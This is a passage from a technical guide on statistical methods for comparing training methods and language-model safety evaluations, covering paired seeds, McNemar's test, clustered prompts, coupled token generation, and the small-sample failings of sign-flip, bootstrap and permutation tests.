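A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ. The usual method converts the observed correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(k − 3) for k pairs. It then computes a confidence interval for z and converts the ends back to correlations. The table shows what a researcher would learn from an observed correlation of 0.8, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

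| Pairs in the pilot | 95% interval for ρ | Pairs the running example would then need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 3 to 23 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 4 to 13 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 4 to 10 |

With three pairs, the formula gives no interval. Five pairs help little, because the result is still compatible with anything from a harmful negative correlation to an almost perfect positive one. The pilot runs should also train for the full length, because two runs that start out similar may diverge later.

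For planning, it is simpler to use the standard deviation of the paired differences, σ_D, which already includes the effect of ρ. Reaching 80% power then takes about 7.8 × σ_D²/Δ² pairs, plus two to allow for the t-distribution. An estimate of σ_D from a small pilot is as uncertain as any other standard deviation estimated from one, so it needs the same inflation, by a factor of 1.56 with five pilot pairs.

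Simulation researchers have also used pilots to choose the design. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* describes a procedure that uses pilot runs of both systems to estimate which variance-reduction scheme will work best. A pilot is seldom necessary just to decide whether to share seeds. Sharing them takes no extra training, and in the running example a correlation of zero would raise the requirement only from 17 runs per arm to 18 pairs. The researcher can pair from the start and use the pilot only to choose the number of pairs.

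Pairing can also make existing baselines more useful. In the running example, a group that reuses 20 existing runs of method A needs about 15 new runs of B if the seeds are unrelated, once the calculation allows for the t-distribution. If the original group had published its code, its software versions and the score for each seed, the second group could train B with matching seeds. With a correlation of 0.8, six new runs would then be enough.

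## Testing language models on the same prompts

Sharing a training seed may do little to make two methods' results more alike. Sharing test prompts is more likely to make them alike, because a request that gets past one language model's safety training often gets past another's. If two models answer the same prompts, each prompt's difficulty affects both scores, and much of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

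To pair by prompt, a researcher takes the difference dᵢ between the two models' scores on each prompt i and analyses those differences. For n prompts with a mean difference of d̄, Miller gives the standard error as

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

Suppose a researcher trains one model with each method from the running example and gives both models the same 100 harmful requests. Model A complies with 30 and model B with 20.

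| | B complies | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complies | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| A refuses | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If compliance scores 1 and refusal 0, the difference is +1 on 14 prompts, −1 on 4 and 0 on the other 82. The formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 2 to 18. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 6.1 points and an interval from −2 to 22. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.55 across prompts. The researcher would need about 220 prompts per model to get the same precision with different prompts for each model.

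Readers cannot do this calculation from the two compliance rates alone, so Miller recommends that papers also report the correlation between the models' scores. Readers can then put that correlation into the same variance formula used for paired runs.

### Counting only the disagreements

For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If both models have the same true compliance rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In the example, 14 of 18 disagreements went against model A. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 3.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.031.

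McNemar's original 1947 version uses an approximation. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which here gives 10²/18 = 5.6 and a p-value of 0.018. The exact coin-toss version is better with so few disagreements.

The test does not use the 82 prompts on which the models agreed. If the researcher added 900 easy requests that both models refused, the difference in compliance would shrink from 10 points to 1, but the p-value would still be 0.031.

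Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of this test to check whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. They stored part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory at lower precision and ran the model on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (p < 0.0001), and the original and compressed versions disagreed on 9% of questions. The standard error of the difference was 0.19 points with pairing and would have been about 0.44 without it.

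The smallest drop they report as significant, 0.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter model, is less convincing. They flag a model if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gives a p-value below 0.05. The lowest of this model's three p-values was 0.025, which a Bonferroni correction would raise to 0.075.

Disagreements alone do not show that a model has changed. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, and 1.3% of the scores differed. When they changed the hardware or the serving software, up to 2.8% differed. The differences went in both directions about equally often.

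Since agreements carry no information, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which models are unlikely to disagree. To compare a model with two compressed versions of it, they ran the original ten times on a large benchmark and removed questions whose score never changed. This cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original and the compressed versions. Removing questions this way is riskier in safety work, because it could remove prompts that the old model always refuses and the new one answers, which a safety test is meant to catch.

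### Prompts that come in families

Both the standard error and McNemar's test assume that the prompts are independent. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption by including several wordings of the same request. If model B hasn't learned to refuse a request, it will probably comply with most of the wordings. Both calculations then treat these responses as separate pieces of evidence, although together they are closer to one.

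*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break EU law while carrying out ordinary office tasks. The researchers wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600 by rewording. One model, Qwen3 8B, acted legally 52.7% of the time. The 95% interval was 49.5% to 55.9% if all 600 requests are treated as independent, and 44.5% to 60.8% after allowing for the similarity between versions of the same request. The second interval is about 2.5 times as wide, so the 600 requests gave only as much precision as about 90 unrelated ones.

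For a paired comparison, Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over families (Σ within the family (dᵢ − d̄))²]

If the deviations within a family tend to have the same sign, they add up and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to what the ordinary formula gives.

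Suppose the 100 requests in the example were really 20 requests in five wordings each, and the differences had a correlation of 0.3 among wordings of the same request. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error would rise from 4.1 to 6.1 points. That would cancel the gain from pairing, and the difference would no longer be significant.

For comparing two models, the relevant correlation within a family of prompts is between the differences in their scores, not between the scores themselves. A request that is equally hard for both models in every wording makes the scores within its family similar but does not affect the differences. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. The paper does not apply that correction to comparisons between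 models, because all four answered the same prompts, which makes those comparisons more precise.

### Prompts, answers and training runs

A comparison of two methods contains noise from the training runs, the sampled answers and the choice of prompts. A different set of prompts might have favoured the other method.

Suppose a researcher trains R models with each method and collects K answers from each model to the same N prompts. The variance of the difference between the methods' averages is then roughly

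ω²/N + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(N × K × R) + 2σ_b²/R

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the methods, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to one prompt, and σ_b² is the between-run variance, which is the same for both methods. Adding prompts shrinks the first two terms, adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second, and training more models shrinks the last two.

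The formula leaves out each trained model's own weaknesses on particular prompts. This is reasonable when all the models start from the same base model, since Chang and colleagues found that such models fail on nearly the same jailbreaks, but not when they start from different base models.

In the example with 100 prompts, the differences had a variance of about 0.17. The next table assumes that 0.07 of this comes from the prompts and 0.10 from the sampling of answers. It uses standard deviations between runs of 2 and 10 points. The first is about what Chang and colleagues' data imply for a new safety-training seed, and the second is from the running example. All standard errors are in percentage points.

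| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Models per method | Standard error for these particular models | For the methods, 2-point spread | For the methods, 10-point spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

The three middle rows all use 500 answers per method. Getting those answers from new prompts is better than repeating old prompts, because new prompts reduce both kinds of test noise. If runs differ by 10 points, only training more models helps much.

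Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of questions and from sampling answers for more than 100,000 pairs of models. After pairing by question, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

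Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. In the example, the rule gives a standard error between 4.0 and 4.6 points, close to the 4.1 from the full calculation. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the rule may not hold for refusals.

Neither of these measurements covers variation between training runs. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would produce on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on another. A significant difference across prompts can therefore come from the training seed alone.

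*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) shows one way to account for variation between training runs. The paper reports two intervals for the same effect, one from resampling the prompts and one from resampling both the prompts and the three training seeds. The second was wider, though three seeds are too few to show the full range of results.

The wording of a prompt is another source of noise in a model's scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance of those scores among questions, rewordings of each question, and repeated runs. Its estimate for rewordings is an upper limit, because it can include some of the randomness in the answers. Separating the two requires several answers to each wording.

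The judge model adds noise too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges graded 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Variation between repeated gradings by the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. A paired comparison mostly cancels out a judge's general strictness, because it affects both models, but not differences in how the judge reacts to the two models' styles. Such differences may be why the gap between DACE and MAGIC depended so much on the judge.

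### How often safety decisions flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much sampling changes models' answers to safety prompts. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of requests that received more than one label averaged 24.9% and ranged from 18% to 28% across models.

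In that one-in-four figure, a request counts as flipped if even one of its 20 answers gets a different label, so the figure is higher than the chance that a second answer would differ from the first. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the request has a 64% chance of counting as flipped. The three-way labelling also raises the figure. With only two labels, it falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

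More requests flipped across the five seeds at temperature 1 (19.4%) than at temperature 0 (7.8%). Some of the flips came from the judge. For one Qwen model, Larsen found 154 requests that got five identical answers at temperature 0, and for nine of these requests the judge still gave the identical answers mixed labels.

For one of the models, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers on 92.5% of requests. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and ten when they come from several temperatures. This is good advice for deciding whether a model refuses a particular request. For comparing two models' compliance rates, one answer per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate. With several answers per prompt, averaging them is better than taking a majority vote. A vote can hide risk, because a request that the model complies with one time in five is labeled a refusal.

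Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it always gives its likelier answer, so its average score rises from 67% to 75%. The noise from sampling answers disappears, but the variance between questions becomes about five times as large. A safety test should use the temperature that users will get.

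### Giving both models the same random draws

Researchers can also reduce the noise from sampling answers by using common random numbers when models generate text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give both models' samplers the same random draws.

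Their sampler draws a random number for each token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. With coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at each step. They pick the same token if they assign the same probabilities, and usually do if the probabilities are close. Sharing the random numbers doesn't change each model's own behaviour, so the expected difference between their average scores stays the same, but the variance of that difference falls.

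Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. Coupled generation needed 40% fewer samples than independent generation to reach the same precision. The reduction was as high as 75% for very similar models, such as compressed versions of one model, and essentially zero for very different models. Both designs used the same questions, so these reductions are in addition to the gain from pairing by prompt.

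Coupling is well suited to comparing two safety-tuned versions of one base model, because they share the vocabulary it requires and may still assign similar probabilities to the same tokens. The gain from coupling will probably be smaller for long answers, because after the two texts diverge, the same random number no longer affects the same choice. Coupling also doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompts or the training run.

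Coupling cannot change which model has the higher average score in the long run, but it can change rankings based on pairwise preferences. For these rankings, a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt, and each model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one good and one bad answer.

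| Model | Chance of the good answer, prompt 1 | Chance of the good answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Independent generation ranks model 3 first and model 1 last, while coupled generation ranks model 1 first. A weaker model sometimes wins a comparison by luck when the draws are independent. If the models share draws, the model less likely to answer a prompt well never wins on that prompt, and many of these lucky wins become ties.

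In this example, the coupled ranking matches the order of the models' average quality. The independent ranking differs because ties count the same as losses in a win rate. If each tie counted as half a win, both designs would rank the models by average quality.

The effect was smaller with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked six Llama models on 500 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Under independent generation, they could not separate an 8-billion-parameter model from its 8-bit compressed version, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. The original ranked higher under coupled generation, at 36.7% against 35.6%. The ranks of the other four models did not change.

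### How many prompts to use

For a comparison of two particular models with one answer per prompt, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × (D − Δ²)/Δ²

where Δ is the difference worth detecting and D is the share of prompts on which the models disagree. With the example's values, Δ = 0.10 and D = 0.18, the formula gives 134 prompts. The more strongly the models' answers correlate, the less they disagree and the fewer prompts the comparison needs.

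| Correlation between the models' answers | Share of disagreements, 30% vs 20% | Prompts needed, 30% vs 20% | Prompts needed, 30% vs 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 291 | 1,248 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 233 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 147 | 625 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 89 | 376 |

If the prompts come in families, the number needed grows by the design effect. At 2.2, the 134 prompts would become 295.

Averaging K answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the total number of answers. If the example's variance splits into 0.07 from prompts and 0.10 from differences between answers to the same prompt, averaging five answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed from 134 to 71. Each model must then give 355 answers instead of 134, so repeated answers make sense mainly when good prompts are scarce.

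Miller's worked example of this calculation contains an arithmetic error. Miller assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Under those assumptions, the variance of the paired difference is 1/12, but the paper uses 1/9. With the correct variance, the calculation gives about 727 questions.

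The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), released in July 2026, automates much of this work. It takes a table with one row for each prompt and model. Its `compare` function runs McNemar's test, a sign-flip test or a bootstrap test on the paired results, and uses the exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Its `cluster_ci` function computes intervals that keep related prompts together.

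The library's `power` function estimates how many prompts a comparison needs. Its default formula assumes that the two models' answers are unrelated, as in the table's first row, so it overestimates the number when the answers are positively correlated. A simulation option accepts a parameter for the share of prompts on which a common difficulty links the two models' results. This parameter differs from the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a correlation from a pilot cannot be substituted for it. Chandrahas describes the simulation's results as indicative. A pilot on 50 or 100 prompts directly estimates D for the formula above and takes little work when both models already exist.

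The table that *evalci* reads has no column for the training run. To make a claim about methods, a researcher with five models per method therefore has to average each model's results over the prompts first. This leaves five scores per method, or five pairs if the runs share seeds.

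## Tests and bootstrap intervals for a handful of pairs

A researcher who trains two methods on shared seeds and averages each run's results over episodes or prompts has one difference per seed, and usually only a few seeds. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at a 2022 conference and found that 11 of the 18 that used a standard robot simulator had only three to five runs. With so few differences, the choice of test can decide whether the result counts as significant.

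### Three analyses of the same six differences

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B from the running example on six shared seeds. Subtracting B's violation rate from A's gives these invented differences, in percentage points:

16, 4, 22, 8, −2, 12

The mean is 10 points in favour of B, and the standard deviation s is 8.6.

**Paired t-test.** This test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

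t = d̄ / (s/√n) = 10 / (8.6/√6) = 10/3.5 = 2.86

With six pairs, the t-distribution has five degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is 0.036. The 95% interval is 10 ± 2.57 × 3.5, or about 1 to 19 points.

**Sign-flip test.** If the methods are equally good, swapping the labels A and B within a pair changes nothing important, so each difference was just as likely to have the opposite sign. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns. The test computes the mean for every pattern and counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Four patterns qualify. The observed pattern gives 10, making all six differences positive gives 10.7, and reversing every sign in these two patterns gives −10 and −10.7. The p-value is therefore 4/64, or 0.0625.

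The test also gives an interval. To find it, we subtract a proposed true difference from all six numbers, run the test, and keep the proposed value if the test does not reject it at the 0.05 threshold. With six pairs, the test rejects only when all six results of the subtraction have the same sign, so the interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest, −2 to 22. It covers the true value in 62 of 64 cases, or 97%.

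The paired bootstrap draws six differences at random from the original six, with replacement, and computes their mean. One resample might contain 22 twice and leave out −2. Software usually repeats this thousands of times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the interval. Six differences have only 46,656 equally likely resamples, few enough to compute them all. The interval is 3.7 to 16.3, and only 28 resamples have a mean of zero or less.

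| Method | Result | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | p = 0.036 | 1 to 19 points |
| Sign-flip test | p = 0.0625 | −2 to 22 points |
| Percentile bootstrap | interval excludes zero | 3.7 to 16.3 points |

The same data are not significant by one method, significant by another, and seem to provide overwhelming evidence by the third. A researcher who chooses the method after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they hoped for, so the choice should come before the experiment.

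All three procedures assume that the pairs are independent. The t-test also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, though the scores themselves need not be, and the two safety methods' scores can have different variances. The sign-flip test does not require normality, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when the null hypothesis is true. The bootstrap assumes that the observed differences resemble the whole population of differences, which is a strong assumption with only six pairs.

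Symmetry is easier to justify for differences than for scores. If two methods have identical score distributions and are interchangeable within each pair, their differences are symmetric even when the scores are heavily skewed. The symmetry assumption can still fail when the methods have equal means but different distributions. Suppose B is about 2 points safer than A on 90% of seeds, but on the other 10% its training fails and it is 18 points worse. The average difference is zero, but six pairs will include no failure 53% of the time, and B would then be significantly safer according to all three statistical methods.

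### The smallest p-value an exact test can give

The sign-flip test is *exact*, meaning that if its assumptions hold, its false positive rate never exceeds the chosen threshold, however few pairs there are. But the observed pattern of signs and its mirror image always count toward the two-sided p-value, so with n pairs that p-value can never be below 2/2ⁿ.

An unpaired permutation test, the kind AdaStop uses, has a similar limit, because there are a limited number of ways to divide a few runs between two methods. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) points out that two equal groups give only half as many distinct two-sided results as there are divisions, because swapping the groups changes only the sign of the test statistic.

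| Pairs, or runs per arm | Smallest p-value, sign-flip test | Smallest p-value, unpaired permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

With five pairs, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot be significant at the 0.05 threshold, no matter how large the differences are. With six, it is significant only if all six differences have the same sign, so the single −2 in the example rules out significance even though it is small. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks before flipping signs, has the same limits and also gives 0.0625 here.

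A one-sided test halves these p-values, so five pairs can reach 0.031. This is legitimate if the researcher decided in advance to look only for an improvement, but not if they switched to a one-sided test because the two-sided test just missed the threshold.

The limit on how small a p-value can be matters more when a study corrects for multiple comparisons. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies exact sign-flip tests to eight paired training seeds and makes six main comparisons. If all eight differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. The strictest Holm threshold for six tests is 0.0083, so eight is the smallest number of seeds that could meet it.

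*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tests how irrelevant material in a prompt affects language models' decisions. Its units are tasks, and all repetitions of a task change sign together because they are not independent. One of its families contains 48 tests, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/48 for any of them to be significant. This requires at least 11 tasks.

### From four seeds to 32 in one study

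Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with random rewards to see how much a model can improve without feedback on which answers are correct. The study is about capability, but it has the same statistical problems as safety fine-tuning studies. It treats the training seed as the unit of replication.

Its published scores show how severely a small number of pairs can limit an exact test. At the end of one model's pretraining, four runs with correct rewards scored 90.5%, 61.5%, 87.0% and 89.0% on a set of arithmetic problems. Runs with random rewards and the same seeds scored 7.0%, 2.0%, 13.0% and 11.5%. The smallest of the four differences is nearly 60 points, but the sign-flip p-value is 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs.

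A paired t-test on the same four differences gives a p-value of 0.0007. The p-value can be lower because the test assumes the differences follow a bell curve and uses that assumption to calculate how unlikely a mean of 74 points would be. An unpaired permutation test can also use four further runs with random rewards, and gives a p-value of 1/495, or 0.002. Strictly, that test requires runs that share a seed to be uncorrelated.

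For other questions, Mao and colleagues had up to 32 seeds. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random text and compared runs that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem with runs that dropped it. Accuracy reached up to 68.5% with the instruction, while no recorded score without it was above 23%.

Thirty-two pairs have about 4.3 billion sign patterns, but a program can compute the exact distribution of their totals without listing them all. Each model answered 200 questions, so every difference is a whole number of questions, and the 32 differences add up to a whole number between −6,400 and 6,400. The program can take the seeds one at a time and keep a count of how many patterns lead to each total.

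The paper divides 290 tests into seven families, with 10 to 150 tests each, and applies the Holm correction within each family. It also reports a stricter correction across all 290. In the largest family, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00033 for any result to be significant, which requires at least 13 runs.

Mao and colleagues chose these analyses after looking at the results. They acknowledge that the correction covers only the tests they listed, not every choice they made along the way. The better evidence comes from a separate family of six tests that they specified before the formal runs. In each of 16 pairs of runs, two versions of a model started from the same LoRA weights and learned from identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version generated the answers, its accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average, and the earlier version's rose by 2.9.

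### Why the bootstrap is overconfident

In the six-pair example, the bootstrap interval was 30% narrower than the t-interval. This happens with any small sample.

The bootstrap fails most obviously when all the differences have the same sign. Every resampled mean then has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. If the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, this happens by chance in 2/2ⁿ of experiments with n pairs, or 25% for three pairs and 6.25% for five. The bootstrap's false positive rate is at least that high.

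In practice it is higher, because the interval is also too narrow when the signs are mixed. Resampled means vary around the observed mean with a standard deviation of

√((n − 1)/n) × s/√n

which is smaller than the usual standard error, s/√n. The percentile method then covers about 1.96 of these standard deviations on each side. For six pairs, this makes the half-width about 1.79 × s/√n, while the t-interval uses 2.57 × s/√n to allow for the uncertainty in s.

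The next table shows the approximate false positive rates that follow for scores with a bell curve, at a nominal rate of 5%.

| Pairs, or runs per arm | All differences share a sign | False positives, paired bootstrap | False positives, unpaired bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | almost never | 7% | 6% |
| 50 | almost never | 5.8% | 5.5% |

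Colas and colleagues (2018) measured the false positive rates of unpaired tests on real training runs. They repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one reinforcement learning algorithm and tested whether the groups differed. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was about 10% for the bootstrap and slightly more than 5% for Welch's t-test.

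In the same paper, the two methods disagreed when comparing two DDPG variants with five seeds each. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, while the bootstrap interval ran from 795 to 2,692 points of return. The lower end may be a misprint, since the reported means and standard deviations imply about 80, but an interval starting there would also exclude zero. With ten seeds, both methods found a significant difference. The bootstrap happened to be right at five seeds, but a method that rejects the null hypothesis too easily will often be right when a difference exists.

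In 2018, Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. A year later, after simulations with several kinds of score distribution, they raised the minimum to 50. The bootstrap's excess of false positives shrinks gradually as the number of runs grows, so the right cut-off depends on how much excess a researcher will tolerate.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) says that the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow for small samples. It therefore calls it backward to choose the bootstrap for small samples, as many researchers do because the method does not assume a normal distribution.

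### Corrections to the bootstrap

One correction keeps the bootstrap standard error but multiplies it by the value from the t-distribution. In the six-pair example, this gives 10 ± 2.57 × 3.2, or 1.8 to 18.2. The standard error is still too small by a factor of √(5/6). Correcting that as well gives the ordinary t-interval, 1 to 19, so for a simple mean, a fully corrected bootstrap of this kind only reproduces a one-line formula.

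The *bootstrap-t* goes further and estimates the multiplier from the data. For each resample, it computes

t* = (resample mean − original mean) / (resample standard deviation/√n)

and finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*. The interval then runs from the original mean minus the upper percentile times s/√n, to the original mean minus the lower percentile times s/√n. The two percentiles can have different sizes, so the interval can extend further on one side when the data are lopsided.

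Intervals for skewed data can need a large adjustment. In one example from *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, an interval with the correct coverage would extend 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it, whereas the percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above.

With very few pairs, the bootstrap-t has the opposite problem, and its intervals can be far too wide. A resample that draws the same difference every time has a standard deviation of zero, which makes t* infinite. With three pairs, this happens in 3 of the 27 possible resamples, which is often enough in each direction to make the 95% interval cover every possible value. With five or six pairs, the interval is usually finite, but a few resamples with tiny standard deviations can still make it very wide.

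### A warning about permutation tests

Colas and colleagues also concluded in 2019 that a permutation test needs at least ten runs per arm, because with fewer it gave too many false positives in their simulations. This seems to contradict the theory, since Mathieu and colleagues describe permutation tests as exact at any sample size for testing whether two methods have the same distribution of scores.

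The published tables suggest that the simulated test was not exact. With two runs per arm and a true effect of 0.5, it was significant 30% of the time, but an exact test could never be significant because its smallest possible p-value is 1/3. With three runs per arm, an exact test's smallest possible p-value is 0.10, yet the simulated test was significant 12% of the time.

The published rates of 30%, 46% and 79% for effects of 0.5, 1 and 2 are close to the chance that every run of the better algorithm outscores every run of the other, which is about 30%, 46% and 77% with two runs per arm. So the test seems to have rejected whenever the observed split was the most extreme one. That would happen if the code did not count the relabellings that reproduce the observed split or its mirror image, which an exact test must treat as equally extreme. The test as described would not reject with two runs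 either, so the error is probably in how the code handled ties.

A test with this fault would have a false positive rate of 33% with two runs per arm, 10% with three, and only about 6% with four or five. This fits the report by Colas and colleagues that excess false positives appeared below five runs. Their warning therefore does not apply to a correctly programmed test, which has no false positives at the 0.05 threshold with two or three runs per arm, but also no power.

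Rounding can also make tied values look different. In an example from the documentation of `permutation_test`, a function in the Python library SciPy, two arrangements that should give identical results differ in the last decimal place, and a naive comparison yields a p-value of 0.146 instead of 0.167. The function prevents this by treating nearly equal values as equal. For a sign-flip test, the user must give it the differences and set the permutation type to `samples`, because the default is for unpaired data.

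For 20 pairs or fewer, a computer can list every arrangement of signs in seconds. When there are too many to list, software draws some at random. If b of m random arrangements are at least as extreme as the observed one, Phipson and Smyth show that the p-value should be (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the observed arrangement too. Using b/m with 20 random arrangements raises the false positive rate at the 0.05 threshold from 5% to 9.5%. With 1,000 arrangements, the rate is 5.1%, but b/m still equals zero about once in 1,000 tests of equal methods, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that including the observed arrangement makes the test exact, provided the random draws do not repeat equivalent arrangements.

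Permutation tests are exact for testing whether distributions are equal, but Mathieu and colleagues note that these tests compare means only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the number of runs increases. They recommend planning for a maximum of at least 30 runs per method, although AdaStop often stops sooner.

When Colas and colleagues compared a symmetric distribution with a skewed one, the rank-based Mann-Whitney test gave many false positives, and the problem got worse with more runs. Welch's test did better, although its false positive rate reached about 10% when one distribution was skewed.

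### Resampling both seeds and episodes

Each difference in a paired comparison usually summarizes many episodes. A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples at both levels:

1. Draw n seeds with replacement. For each one drawn, take both methods' trained policies together.
2. Within each drawn pair, draw episodes with replacement. If both policies faced the same layouts, use the same draws for both.
3. Compute the mean difference, and repeat a few thousand times.

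Drawing the two methods' seeds separately would discard the pairing. Skipping the first step would treat the trained policies as the only ones that matter, which is the pseudo-replication described earlier.

The second step is often unnecessary. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 7 points across six seeds, and limited testing adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each measured difference. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, as in the example.

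| What the bootstrap resamples | Typical standard error |
|---|---|
| Episodes only | 2.0 points |
| Pairs of runs only | 3.2 points |
| Pairs of runs, then episodes | 3.8 points |
| Correct value | 3.5 points |

Resampling pairs already includes the testing noise, because that noise is part of each measured difference, so resampling the episodes as well counts it twice. With six pairs, the double counting more than offsets the bootstrap's tendency to underestimate the standard error. The interval is still too narrow, with a half-width of 1.96 × 3.8 = 7.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the t-interval. It is simpler to average the episodes first and run a paired t-test on the six differences.

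*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a two-level paired bootstrap to compare two ways of compressing language models, with five paired seeds and 2,000 resamples. Adding test questions would not make such an interval reliable, because five seeds can easily agree in sign by luck. The paper also lists the difference for each seed, so readers can check whether the seeds agree. Any study with this few pairs could list its differences in one line.

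When all the models answer the same prompts, the bootstrap should draw one set of prompts per repetition and use it for every seed. If each pair of models got its own random draw, chance differences in prompt selection would partly average out across pairs, although in the real experiment they affect every pair alike. The bootstrap should also draw related prompts as a group. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, whose questions share sources of evidence, bases its intervals on variation across both seeds and sources.

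### Many tasks with a few runs each

A benchmark with many tasks gives the bootstrap more scores to resample. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each task. With 26 Atari games and three runs per game, every resample contains three runs of each game, and a summary of all 78 scores varies much less than an average of three.

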